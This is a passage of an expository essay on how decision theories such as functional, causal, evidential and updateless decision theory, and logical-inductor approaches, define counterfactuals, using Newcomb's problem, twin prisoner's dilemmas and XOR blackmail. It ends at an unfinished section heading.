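# Counterfactuals in functional decision theory and in logical induction: well-defined versus realistic

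## Why an agent needs to reason about actions it will not take

In decision theory, a counterfactual is a statement of what would happen if an agent took a given action. An agent that chooses by comparing its options needs one such statement for every option, and all but one of them will concern an action it does not take. Decision theorists disagree about where these statements should come from. Some proposals, including functional decision theory (FDT), start from a description of the decision problem as a function of the agent and work out what that function returns when the agent's output changes. Others let the agent learn what tends to follow each action from its own record and the records of agents like it.

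### Expected utility and the word "if"

Nearly all parties to the dispute accept the same rule of choice. The agent gives each possible outcome a utility, a number that measures how much the agent wants it. It then takes the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average of those numbers weighted by how probable each outcome is if the agent takes that action. In symbols,

EU(a) = Σⱼ P(oⱼ if a) × U(oⱼ)

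where a is the action, the oⱼ are the possible outcomes and U(oⱼ) is the utility of each.

The difficulty is how to interpret the word "if". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* opens with a student who concludes that he should not study for an exam, because studying would be wasted effort whether he passes or fails. If passing is worth 10 to him, the effort of studying is worth −2, and studying raises his chance of passing from 0.5 to 0.9, then studying has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7, and not studying has 0.5 × 10 = 5. His mistake was to treat his chance of passing as the same whether or not he studied.

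The harder cases raise the same question of what an agent should hold fixed and what it should let vary. Following the philosopher James Joyce, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, therefore treat rival decision theories as different readings of the "if" in "if I took this action".

### A program that asks what else it could do

An agent that is a deterministic program in a deterministic world will select exactly one action. The program and its input determine the output, just as the rules of addition determine that 6288 + 1048 is 7336. When the agent asks what would happen if it acted otherwise, it is therefore supposing something that its own program rules out. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) ask how to construct this alternative world, in which "a deterministic part of the environment does something it doesn't".

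*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates the difficulty with two characters. Alexei plays a video game from outside it. For him, the game is a function from button presses to pictures on a screen, so he can look for the input with the best result. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to influence. She has no function that takes her choices as input. Her environment contains her, and the action she takes is one more fact about it.

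Few agents know what they will do before they finish deliberating, but an agent that can inspect its own source code may work out its action in advance. It then can't use ordinary conditional probability to evaluate the actions it is certain it will not take. The probability of B given A is the probability of both divided by the probability of A, which for such an action is zero divided by zero.

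A little noise makes the fraction well defined, but an agent that relies on it can still reason badly. In one of Demski and Garrabrant's cases, an agent is confident that it will take the left path, and it could only end up on the right one if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It concludes that if it goes right, it has probably gone insane, which would have bad consequences. So it goes left, regardless of where the paths lead. People seem to manage better. Someone who knows that she will take a $10 note over a $5 one may find it absurd to imagine taking the $5, but she still sees that it would leave her poorer. Some formal agents in this "five-and-ten problem" instead reason their way to taking the $5.

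### Conditioning and intervening

In evidential decision theory, "if I take this action" means conditioning on the action, so the agent calculates how probable each outcome is given that it took the action. Causal decision theory treats the "if" as an intervention. Using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's method, the agent draws a graph with an arrow from each cause to its effects, deletes the arrows leading into its own action, sets the action, and recomputes only the effects of that action.

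Yudkowsky and Soares use a choice between a $1 bill and a $100 bill to show the difference between learning that an agent took an action and making her take it. If we learn that a rational agent took the $1, she probably had a good reason, such as a strange man nearby paying $1,000 for $1 bills. If we instead intervene in the actual situation and make her take the $1, she is just $99 worse off.

The standard test case is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. It may take only the opaque box or take both. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time has already put the million in the opaque box if she expected the agent to take only that box, and left it empty otherwise.

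| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose utility is measured in dollars. An agent that conditions on its choice calculates that, given that it takes one box, the million is there with probability 0.99, for an expected value of $990,000. Given that it takes both, the probability is 0.01 and the expected value is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000, so it takes one box. An agent that intervenes reasons that the predictor has already acted, so its choice has no causal effect on the contents of the box. Whatever the probability p that the box is full, one box is worth $1,000,000 × p and two boxes are worth $1,000 more, so it takes both. A good predictor can follow this reasoning, so the agent usually gets $1,000.

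Philosophers have never agreed on which of these agents chose well. Those who favour one box point out that one-boxers end up richer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, causal decision theorists answer that the problem rewards irrationality. They can grant that it is rational, before the prediction, to cultivate a disposition to take one box, and still hold that taking only one box after the boxes are filled gives up $1,000.

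Conditioning also gives a bad answer in the smoking lesion problem. In an imaginary world, smoking does no harm, but a lesion causes both a love of smoking and a fatal cancer. An agent that conditions on its actions refrains from smoking, even if it would enjoy it, because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion. Yet its choice cannot affect whether it has the lesion. Some defenders of evidential decision theory have refined it so that the agent smokes. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that the refined agent also takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, so the theory loses its advantage there. They want an agent that smokes and takes one box, which neither conditioning nor causal intervention seems to produce.

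### The prisoner's dilemma against a copy

A second case shows more clearly what a causal intervention leaves out. Two players who cannot communicate each choose to cooperate or defect. The numbers are the agent's own utilities.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 3 | 1 |

Now suppose the other player is an exact copy of the agent, a deterministic program with the same code and the same input, and both know it. Neither choice causes the other, so an agent that intervenes assigns the same probability p to its copy cooperating, whichever action it considers. Cooperation is then worth 2p, and defection is worth 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1. Defection is worth more for every p, so the agent and its copy both defect, and each gets 1. An agent that conditions, and has not already worked out its own choice, expects its copy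 to choose as it does. It compares 2 for cooperation with 1 for defection, and cooperates.

David Lewis pointed out in 1979 that this is Newcomb's problem with the copy in the predictor's place, and many causal decision theorists accept defection for the same reason that they accept taking both boxes. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, object that the causal calculation gives weight to the payoffs 3 and 0, which arise only if the two programs choose differently, and they cannot. The players' choices are logically linked even though there is no causal link between the players at the moment of choice, and the intervention cuts that logical link.

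Cooperation can be the better choice even when the copy is imperfect. If the other player matches the agent's choice nine times in ten, cooperating yields 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 on average and defecting yields 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2. With these payoffs, an agent that takes the correlation into account does better by cooperating whenever the chance of a match exceeds three in four.

In their 2014 paper, Soares and Fallenstein concede that causal decision theory gives the right advice to a programmer who can change one player's code after the copying and before the game, which is to make that player defect. If she is instead writing the program that both players will run, she should write one that cooperates. In the first case she varies one player's act, and in the second she varies the output of a function that both players compute. An agent in the middle of the game has to decide which of these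 to vary when it considers what would happen if it acted differently, and Yudkowsky and Soares choose the function's output.

### Supposing what logic rules out

If a decision function returns "cooperate" on a given input, it does so by logical necessity, so it doesn't return "defect" on that input in any possible world. Philosophers call a counterfactual whose "if" clause is impossible a counterpossible, and the best-known theories of counterfactuals handle these badly. Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis held, roughly, that "if A were the case, C would be" is true when C holds in the possible worlds most similar to ours where A holds. If A holds in no possible world, the sentence is trivially true, whatever C is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) gives the example that if Hobbes had squared the circle, he would have eliminated world hunger.

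The material conditional is useless to an agent that is still deliberating. If the agent will in fact cooperate, then "if I defected, I would get 3" is true, and so are "if I defected, I would get 1" and "if I defected, I would get 0", because a material conditional with a false antecedent is always true. The agent therefore can't use these statements to rank its options.

There is reason to think that some counterpossibles are false all the same, and Jenny (2018), in *Counterpossibles in Science*, takes it from mathematics. The validity problem is the problem of deciding, for any sentence of predicate logic, whether it is logically valid. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm solves it. Algorithms are abstract objects, Jenny argues, so if no such algorithm exists then none could have existed. Now compare two sentences:

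- If some algorithm solved the validity problem, then some algorithm would also solve the halting problem (deciding whether a given computation will ever stop).
- If some algorithm solved the validity problem, then some algorithm would also pick out the true sentences of arithmetic.

The counterfactual "if validity were decidable, the halting problem would be decidable" is true, but "if validity were decidable, arithmetic truth would be decidable" is false. A machine with an infallible source of answers about validity could use them to decide whether programs halt, but not to decide every sentence of arithmetic. The Stalnaker–Lewis account makes both counterfactuals true. On that account, any undecidable problem would reduce to any other, and the theory of relative computability would have nothing of its own to study.

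Williamson still defends the orthodox view in *Counterpossibles*, holding that none of these sentences is false and that some look false because people assess counterfactuals with a quick and fallible rule of thumb. *The counterpossibles of science* raises a different worry, that philosophers may be reading counterpossibles into the work of scientists who never asserted them. This worry applies less to Jenny's case, because standard textbooks do introduce the subject this way. Martin Davis's textbook, for example, includes the question "If we could solve P, what else could we solve?"

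Even if Jenny is entirely right, the agent still lacks what it needs. Her pair shows that an impossible supposition can have some consequences and lack others, and the mathematics of computability settles which. Nothing comparable settles what a predictor would have done if a certain decision function had returned "two boxes". Yudkowsky and Soares admit that the lack of a satisfactory account of such counterfactuals is their theory's main drawback compared with causal decision theory. They consider the gap technical, since mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an open conjecture were false. That comparison is fair for an agent that does not yet know its own output, but weaker for one that has already proved what it will do.

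### Two kinds of answer

The labels "FDT-style" and "logical-inductor-style" are descriptive, and neither names an established school.

An FDT-style counterfactual comes from a description of the problem that is available to the agent before it chooses. Usually this description is an embedding, an explicit function that takes the agent's action and returns the resulting outcome or utility. An embedding may also take a policy, a rule that assigns an action to every observation the agent might make. For the game against a copy, the embedding sends "cooperate" to 2 and "defect" to 1, because whoever wrote it knew that both players run the same program. FDT itself uses a graph of logical dependence for the same purpose. In either version, the agent substitutes a different output for its own and reads off the value. Demski and Garrabrant remark that people who describe a decision problem from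 outside have already divided the world into an agent and a remainder with an agent-shaped hole, and that making this division is most of the work.

A logical-inductor-style counterfactual comes from learning. A logical inductor is a computable process that assigns changing probabilities to mathematical sentences so that no efficient trader, betting at those probabilities, can exploit it without limit. These include sentences about what a program outputs and what utility results. The counterfactual for an action is the utility that the inductor expects conditional on that action, given what it has learned from the record of the agent and of similar agents. For example, Benson-Tilsen's *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals* describes agents that learn from what other agents did and from what various traders predicted. An action that nobody takes adds nothing to the record,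 which is the first obstacle listed in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*. A common remedy is exploration, in which the agent takes each action with some small frequency to observe what follows.

An FDT-style counterfactual is well defined for every action the embedding covers, whether or not the agent takes it, but it is only as accurate as the embedding. A logical-inductor-style counterfactual is based on what happened when the agent and others like it acted. This can make it realistic, but it may be badly wrong where there are few such cases.

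## Substituting a different output into a given problem

An agent using functional decision theory treats its decision as the output of a mathematical function that takes the agent's beliefs, goals and observations and returns an action. To work out what would happen if it acted differently, the agent supposes that the function returns a different action. It then changes everything in its model of the world that depends on the function's output and leaves the rest as it was.

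### Subjunctive dependence

Yudkowsky and Soares say that when two physical systems compute the same function, their behaviours "subjunctively depend" on that function. In their example, two working calculators on opposite sides of the world both show 7336 when they add 6288 and 1048, although neither affects the other. The calculators would agree even without a shared history, for instance if humans and aliens had built them independently.

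Subjunctive dependence requires more than correlation. If a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, the Tokyo one would still be pink had the Paris one been green. Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. For example, a scribe who copies down what the Paris calculator shows would have written a different number if the calculator had shown one.

A predictor with a good model of the agent resembles the second calculator. If her model is imperfect, the link is weaker but remains, just as a slightly unreliable calculator is still a good guide to another. The lesion in the smoking problem does not model anybody's decision, so its link with smoking is more like the shared colour. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on this difference to get an agent that both takes one box and smokes.

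### The rule

Yudkowsky and Soares write the rule for causal decision theory as

CDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | do(Act = a), Obs = x)

and their own rule as

FDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

Here P is the agent's probability distribution, G is a graph of what depends on what, x is what the agent has observed, and V is utility. E is expected value, and argmax picks the action that makes it highest. The "do" operator is Pearl's intervention on a node of the graph, also called surgery.

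The expression FDT(P, G, x) appears on both sides of the equation. On the left it is the action the agent takes, and on the right it names a variable in the agent's model that stands for the output of its decision procedure on these inputs. This circularity is harmless because an agent can have a variable for a quantity without knowing its value. A theorem that Stephen Kleene published in 1938 shows how to build a data structure that contains an accurate description of itself.

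Unlike the causal rule, FDT's rule intervenes on the decision function's output instead of the physical act, and it doesn't condition on "Obs = x". An FDT agent uses its observation to select which node to set, so an agent that has seen x sets the output of its procedure on input x. This difference matters when a predictor's behaviour determines what the agent sees.

### The rule at work

In the graph for Newcomb's problem, one arrow runs from the decision function's output to the agent's act and another runs from that output to the prediction. The prediction determines what is in the opaque box, and those contents and the act together determine the payoff.

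1. It sets the node to "one box". Its act becomes "one box" with certainty. The predictor is right 99% of the time, so the probability that the opaque box is full becomes 0.99, and the expected payoff is $990,000.
2. It sets the node to "both boxes". The probability that the box is full becomes 0.01, and the expected payoff is $11,000.
3. It returns the output with the higher value, and takes one box.

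An agent that conditions on its act gets the same two figures, but only if it assigns each act a nonzero probability beforehand. Surgery overwrites the node's earlier probability, so the FDT agent's forecast of its own behaviour does not affect the calculation.

An FDT agent that knows it is going to take one box is 99% sure that the million is there, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this is no reason to take the extra $1,000 as well. They say the agent has to ask what would be the case if its function returned "both boxes", and in that case the predictor would probably have foreseen it and left out the million. The agent can reason this way without believing that anything travels back in time.

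FDT's recommendation depends on whether there is an arrow from the function's output to the prediction. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes, the agent has blue eyes, and the predictor goes by eye colour alone. A different output from the agent's function would not have changed her prediction, so there is no arrow. Surgery on the output therefore does not change the probability that the box is full, and the FDT agent takes both boxes.

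In the prisoner's dilemma against a copy, the arrows run from the function's output to both players' acts. The agent cooperates because setting the output to "cooperate" makes both players cooperate, for a utility of 2, while setting it to "defect" makes both defect, for a utility of 1.

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, compare this graph with the one a causal decision theorist would draw. In the causal theorist's graph, the shared source code is a common cause of the two players' policies. Setting the agent's policy cuts its link to the source code and leaves the copy's policy unchanged, so defection is the better choice. In the FDT graph, an arrow runs from the agent's policy to its copy's. The intervention is the same in both cases, so the different advice comes entirely from the different graphs.

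### Embeddings

If someone can write down the whole problem, the agent can do without a graph. Let A be the set of available actions. An embedding is a function

E : A → ℝ

that takes an action and returns a utility, or an expected utility where chance is involved. The agent takes the action with the highest E(a). To build an embedding, one finds every place in the problem where the agent's output matters and puts a there.

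In the game against a copy, let u(x, y) be the agent's utility when it plays x and the other player plays y. Then

E(a) = u(a, a)

which is 2 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. In Newcomb's problem, let u(x, y) be the payoff when the agent does x and the predictor expected y, and let a′ be the option other than a. Then

E(a) = 0.99 × u(a, a) + 0.01 × u(a, a′)

which gives $990,000 and $11,000 again. Now replace the copy with a stranger who has no connection to the agent and cooperates with probability q. The embedding becomes

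E(a) = q × u(a, cooperate) + (1 − q) × u(a, defect)

and defecting is worth exactly 1 more than cooperating, whatever q is. The agent's action now fills only the agent's own slot, where against a copy it filled both.

*Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)*, which sets out a decision theory for logical inductors, draws the same contrast for the game of chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. One function puts the agent's action into both drivers' slots, and another puts it only into the agent's own. The text calls such functions "embedders" and, for problems that recur, defines an embedder as a sequence of randomised functions, one for each time step. It also requires that a computer can approximate the distribution of results for any computable input, since otherwise an embedder might have values that nobody could work out.

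### An answer for every action

An embedding is a function on A, so it has a value for every action in A. To find out what would happen if the agent defected, one evaluates E(defect). The calculation doesn't use the probability that the agent defects, so it works even if that probability is zero or no agent has ever defected. *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* uses the term "objective counterfactuals" here. After each round of a repeated problem, one can compute what the other action would have earned.

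This makes a practical difference in cases like the earlier one, where the agent went left because it linked the right path with a cosmic ray. In a version from Yudkowsky and Soares, an agent must take either $1 or $100. With a tiny probability ε, a cosmic ray makes it do the opposite of what it decided, and it then has to pay $1,000 for a medical check-up. An agent that conditions on its act and expects to take the $1 will take it, because it also links the other option with a cosmic ray. It never learns otherwise from experience, because it gets the $100 only when a ray has struck, and then it loses $900 overall.

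An agent with an embedding compares the two outputs directly:

E($100) = (1 − ε) × 100 + ε × (1 − 1,000)

E($1) = (1 − ε) × 1 + ε × (100 − 1,000)

If ε is one in a million, these come to just under $100 and just under $1. Neither line includes how often the agent has taken the $100 in the past.

Substitution also avoids the contradiction in supposing that the program gives a different output. A deterministic program that cooperates cannot defect on the same input, but E(defect) is only the value of a function at one of its inputs. The choice of E still requires an assumption about what else would have been different if the program had defected. For example, using u(a, a) for the game against a copy assumes that the copy would have defected too.

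### When the environment depends on the whole policy

Some environments respond to what the agent would do in situations it is not in. For these, the embedding's input has to be a policy, which is a function π from the set O of possible observations to A. The embedding takes the whole policy and returns a utility, E(π).

A participant in an online exchange, *Let's Discuss Functional Decision Theory*, gives an example. The agent wakes in a room that is either red or blue and must press button A or button B. A predictor works out which button the agent would have pressed in a room of the other colour, and pays $100 if the two buttons differ. So E(π) is $100 when π(red) and π(blue) differ and $0 otherwise, and the policy "A in red, B in blue" always wins the $100.

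Suppose instead that an agent varies only its action in the room it is in. In the red room, pressing A is worth $100 times the probability that it would press B in a blue room, and pressing B is worth $100 times the probability that it would press A there. If it thinks it is equally likely to press either button in a blue room, it has no reason to prefer either in the red room, and if it breaks ties the same way in both rooms, it gets nothing.

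Yudkowsky and Soares say in their footnotes that they prefer to choose among policies, but state their rule in terms of actions for simplicity. They thought the difference mattered only in problems with several agents, and the button example was a reply to that claim. Varying the whole policy solves the problem whether or not one counts the predictor as a second agent.

When the agent acts many times, the environment is a function that takes the policy and the observations so far and returns a probability for each possible next observation. The environment and a policy together determine the probability of every complete history, and E(π) is the expected utility over those histories. The values are still computable, though perhaps only in principle. With two actions, two possible observations and ten moves, the agent might have to act in any of 1,023 situations, so there are 2¹⁰²³ policies,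 a number with 308 digits.

Working with policies also avoids contradictions in some problems. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the agent can see into both boxes before it chooses. Suppose the predictor puts a million dollars in the second box if and only if she expects the agent to take that box alone. An agent that takes both boxes when it sees the million, and only the second box when it doesn't, will falsify every prediction, however accurate she is supposed to be. According to MacDermott and colleagues, the prediction and the decision then depend on each other, so any graph of the problem contains a loop.

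The usual repair is to have the predictor predict what the agent would do *on seeing a full box*. This is a fact about the agent's policy, so it is well defined whatever the agent later sees. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the policy of taking one box when it is full and both when it is empty has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010. Always taking both has an expected value of 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. An agent that waits until it sees the million and then compares its two actions takes both boxes, because taking both is then worth $1,000 more.

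### XOR blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein devised a problem in which it is easy to mistake good news for a good result. There is a 1% chance that the agent's house has termites, which would do $10,000 of damage. An honest and perfectly accurate predictor finds out whether the house has termites and predicts whether the agent would send her $100 on receiving a certain letter. She sends the letter if either the house has termites or the agent would pay, but not both (logicians call this XOR). The letter explains all this, and the agent receives it.

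As a function of the agent's policy, the problem looks like this:

| Policy on receiving the letter | No termites (99%) | Termites (1%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | Letter comes, −$100 | No letter, −$10,000 | −$199 |
| Refuse | No letter, $0 | Letter comes, −$10,000 | −$100 |

Paying costs 0.99 × $100 + 0.01 × $10,000 = $199 on average, and refusing costs 0.01 × $10,000 = $100. The chance of termites is 1% under both policies. The policy changes only when the letter comes and whether the agent pays, so the agent should refuse.

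By contrast, an agent that conditions on its act after reading the letter concludes that paying implies no termites and a loss of $100, while refusing implies termites and a loss of $10,000. So it pays, and the predictor can collect $100 from it in 99 cases out of 100. Better self-knowledge doesn't help, because the agent pays even if it knows that it is an agent that pays.

Causal decision theory also gets the right answer here, but Yudkowsky and Soares point out that it relies on an odd counterfactual. A causal agent with termites concludes that if it had paid, the letter would still have come and it would also have lost the money, which would mean the infallible predictor had made a mistake. An FDT agent concludes that if it had paid, the letter would never have come.

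Levinstein and Soares use larger sums, and their algebra charges the paying agent for its payment whether or not there are termites. With the sums used here, that would give −$200 instead of −$199, and refusing is better than either. The table leaves out the extra dollar because an agent that would pay never gets the letter when it has termites, so it doesn't pay in that case.

### The map of what depends on the decision

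FDT needs a way to substitute one output for another and a map of what else changes when the output does. Pearl's surgery performs the substitution. The theory, as Yudkowsky and Soares state it, takes the map as an input.

Yudkowsky and Soares would have liked an operator that takes any sentence of logic and updates the agent's probabilities to what they would be if that sentence were true. They say it is not clear how to define one, so they use the graph G instead. Their treatment of the smoking lesion shows how much then depends on G. By renaming the variables, they turn the agent's probabilities for Newcomb's problem into probabilities for the smoking lesion, so that "one box" becomes "refrain" and "full" becomes "alive". An agent that only conditions on its action must treat the two problems alike. The FDT agent treats them differently because it draws an arrow from its decision to the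 prediction but none from its decision to the cancer. The probabilities, which are the same in both problems, don't determine where those arrows go.

Pearl explained how to infer the arrows of a causal graph from observation and experiment. Yudkowsky and Soares say that nobody has done the same for other kinds of subjunctive dependence, and they call this "perhaps the largest open problem in the study of functional decision theory". They are unsure whether Pearl's framework allows a satisfactory solution. Levinstein and Soares add that the theory needs an account of when two different algorithms are similar enough for their outputs to vary together, because most predictors run only an approximation of the agent.

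MacDermott and colleagues compare how evidential, causal and FDT agents could learn what they need to know. An evidential agent can watch similar agents face the same problem and record what they do and what they get. A causal agent can in principle run a trial that randomly assigns actions to similar agents, provided that the predictor could not have foreseen the assignment. But MacDermott and colleagues know of no experiment that would show how the world would be if a function returned an output other than its actual one. They conclude that nobody can yet say how an FDT agent could learn this, "even in principle".

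*Operationalizing FDT*, a more recent attempt, has the agent start with an intuitive guess at the graph, check whether its probabilities for the relevant logical facts show the independences the graph implies, and revise the graph until they do. This check doesn't work when the agent already knows the facts, because its probabilities are then all close to 0 or 1 and show no pattern. The proposed fix is to use probabilities from before the agent knew the facts, perhaps from an earlier stage of a logical inductor. This improves on taking the graph as given, but it still starts with a guess, and *Operationalizing FDT* says that a proper formalisation would have to do without one. Different graphs can also imply the same independences but give different results under surgery.

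### Conditioning on logical facts

Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory in 2009, prefers not to use a causal graph. FDT draws heavily on his theory, in which the agent also asks what follows if its program returns one output or another. But Dai would have the agent condition on a sentence such as "this source code returns that action", using probabilities that reflect its uncertainty about both logic and the world. He finds this simpler and knows of no compelling argument for using causal graphs. In remarks reproduced in *Let's Discuss Functional Decision Theory*, Soares gives this disagreement as one reason Dai declined to co-author the FDT paper. Soares adds that he tried to keep the formalisation general enough to include Dai's approach.

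The paper does leave room for it. A footnote gives an evidential version of FDT, in which the agent chooses the action that maximises

E(V | FDT(P, x) = a)

Under this rule, the agent conditions on the logical statement that its decision function returns a, without using "do" or the graph G. This statement is false for every action but one, and Yudkowsky and Soares say that they lack a formal definition of probabilities conditional on false sentences of logic, so they fall back on the graph.

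MacDermott and colleagues are more hopeful about conditioning. Their "updateless" evidential agent conditions on its policy and ignores what it has observed. In the problems they consider, it does exactly what an FDT agent does:

| | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb | Game against a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Causal | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
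| Updateless causal | One box | One box | Defect |
| Updateless evidential | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |

They think the last two differ only in problems that may not make sense anyway, such as the smoking lesion, and that the evidential version is probably an adequate substitute. It needs only correlations, which an agent can observe.

Some would consider the difference larger. *Operationalizing FDT* imagines an agent that finds a proof that it will either die soon or burn $10, but not both. Burning the money does nothing to keep the agent alive. An agent that conditions on its decision still burns the money, because burning it implies survival, while an agent that cuts the arrows into its decision before conditioning keeps the $10. The paper allows that perhaps no agent with sensible beliefs could be in this position, so the case may not settle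 much. *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners’ Dilemma* also distinguishes a causal from an evidential form of updateless decision theory. It treats the causal form as standard but argues that the evidential form is clearly preferable in some problems.

The name "FDT" can refer to different versions of the theory. According to one contributor to *Let’s Discuss Functional Decision Theory*, FDT's authors meant the name to cover the whole family of such views, but some people now use it only for the versions closest to causal decision theory. An FDT-style counterfactual, in the sense used here, requires an embedding or a graph that is in place before the agent chooses. An evidential FDT agent might have neither. If it took its probabilities for sentences about its own output from a logical inductor, its beliefs about an untaken action would depend on what the inductor had learned.

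## What can be proved optimal when the problem is given

An agent that has the correct embedding and the time to evaluate it for every policy can pick the policy with the highest value. No agent does better in expectation, and the proof takes one line. Optimality is harder to prove, and sometimes fails, when the agent must work out the embedding itself and the embedding contains a prediction of what the agent will conclude.

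### Picking the whole policy at once

Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT) has two versions, and McAllister, in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, defines both exactly. The later version, UDT1.1, chooses a policy. The agent's world is a list of programs, and the agent cares about how they run. Let H be a complete record of one way they might all run, and U(H) its utility. The agent also needs what Dai calls a mathematical intuition. This is a function M(f, H) that gives the probability that the programs run as H records if the agent implements the policy f. The value of a policy is

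EU(f) = Σ M(f, H) × U(H)

where the sum covers every record H. Before it looks at any input, the agent computes this value for each policy and finds f*, the policy with the highest value. When an input X arrives, it returns f*(X).

EU takes a policy and returns an expected utility, so it is an embedding. The optimality result is

EU(f*) ≥ EU(f) for every policy f

and it holds because f* is the maximum. It assumes that there is a best policy to find, which is certain if the policies are finite in number. It also assumes that M is right about what would happen, that the world responds to the agent's policy and not to the calculation behind it, and that success means expected utility as judged before any observation. This is nearly a definition. UDT1.1 identifies the best policy with the one that has the highest prior expected utility, and then selects that policy. The hard part is M, and McAllister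 notes that Dai does not go into how the mathematical intuition works.

Soares and Fallenstein point out that an agent choosing among policies can always choose to behave as if it had waited for its observations before deciding. So it never does worse in prior expectation than an agent that waits, and it sometimes does better because the waiting agent cannot always behave as if it had chosen a policy.

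In one example, a researcher has an agent's source code and can predict the agent perfectly. She also has a virus that will cost each of them at least $150 million unless the agent wires her $100 million within a day. She dislikes risk, so she will release the virus only if she is sure that the agent would pay. An agent that decides after the release pays, because losing $100 million is better than losing at least $150 million. She foresees this and releases the virus. An agent that compares policies values paying at −$100 million and refusing at $0, because she won't release the virus if she predicts that the agent would refuse.

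Choosing among policies does not help if the embedding is wrong. Soares and Fallenstein describe a variant in which the researcher works from the agent's original source code, and the agent can rewrite itself after the theft but before the researcher decides whether to blackmail it. Suppose the agent chooses a policy using a causal graph in which the copy the researcher examines is causally separate from the agent. Refusing then appears to do nothing to prevent the blackmail, so the agent pays. This is the best policy according to the agent's embedding, which leaves out the link between the agent and the copy.

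### Why choosing each action separately can fail

Dai's original version, now called UDT1.0, waits for the input X and then evaluates each possible output Y:

EU_X(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, H) × U(H)

UDT1 returns the output with the highest prior expected utility. Like UDT1.1, it still counts the worlds that an observation rules out, but it varies only one output at a time. Dai had assumed that these separate choices would produce the best policy because the agent's outputs on different inputs are logically linked. He then found an apparent counterexample, according to his account, which is reproduced in a comment on *UDT1.01*.

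It is another form of the red and blue rooms problem. The world runs the agent on inputs 1 and 2, and the agent gets $20 in total if one run outputs A and the other outputs B.

UDT1.0 can win this game with a suitable mathematical intuition, M. Suppose M implies that run 1 will output A whatever run 2 does, and that run 2 will output B whatever run 1 does. Then run 1 calculates that A is worth $20 and B is worth nothing, run 2 calculates the reverse, and the agent gets $20. But UDT1.0 doesn't require M to have these implications, and if M does have them, it already contains a coordinated policy.

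The separate choices can also settle on a poor policy when there are no ties to break. Suppose the two runs together earn $20 if both output B, $10 if both output A, and nothing if they differ. If each run expects the other to output A, then A is worth $10 and B is worth nothing, so both output A. Each run's expectation is correct, and neither could gain by changing its own output alone, yet the agent gets half of what was available. UDT1.1 compares the four policies directly:

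| Output on input 1 | Output on input 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $10 |
| A | B | $0 |
| B | A | $0 |
| B | B | $20 |

*UDT1.01* describes the situation as a single game whose players are the versions of the agent that receive different observations. The players all have the same utility function, but the game can still have a Nash equilibrium (a set of moves from which no player gains by deviating alone) that is worse for everyone than another set of moves. A player that optimises only its own move may stay at the worse equilibrium.

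An agent can choose its action for each observation separately and still get an optimal policy if the policy's expected utility is a sum with one term for each observation, and each term depends only on the action taken after that observation. Maximising every term then maximises the sum. A predictor can break this condition by making the payoff depend on any combination of the actions the agent would take in different situations. With four situations and two actions in each, the predictor can assign a separate payoff to each of the sixteen combinations.

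According to the UDT entry on the online forum LessWrong, FDT does not include the UDT1.1 fix. The guarantee above therefore covers FDT only when its agent chooses among policies.

### The cost of the search

Suppose the agent acts for n steps, with |O| possible observations and |A| actions at each. It might have to act after any sequence of fewer than n observations, and there are roughly |O|ⁿ of these. If evaluating one policy takes time T(n), then checking every policy takes about

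|A|^(|O|ⁿ) × T(n)

The exponent is exponential in n, so the running time is double-exponential. The earlier case, with two actions, two observations and ten moves, had 2¹⁰²³ policies. An eleventh move raises that to 2²⁰⁴⁷, twice the square of the previous number.

A better search method can't avoid this in general. For any policy π, there is an environment that pays 1 if the agent follows π in every conceivable situation and 0 if it departs from π anywhere. Suppose an agent learns about its environment only by testing policies, and has tested all but π and one other. If every test returned 0, the agent can't tell which of the two remaining policies earns 1. *UDT1.01* concludes that further progress requires restrictions on the environments the agent might face.

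Writing down the problem is as hard as solving it. A table of the probability of each next observation, for every history and every policy, needs about |O| × |O|ⁿ × |A|^(|O|ⁿ) entries, which is around 2¹⁰³⁴ for the ten-move case. *UDT1.01* observes that UDT1.1, despite being called "updateless", therefore relies on an enormous amount of data about its environment. UDT1.1 receives this data in the problem description, "with no explanation of where it comes from", rather than collecting it as it goes, as an ordinary learner does.

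This difficulty hardly matters for the small puzzles that decision theorists discuss. Newcomb's problem has two policies, as does each of the blackmail problems. The puzzle's author also supplies the data, for instance by stipulating that the predictor is right 99% of the time.

### Which problems are a fair test

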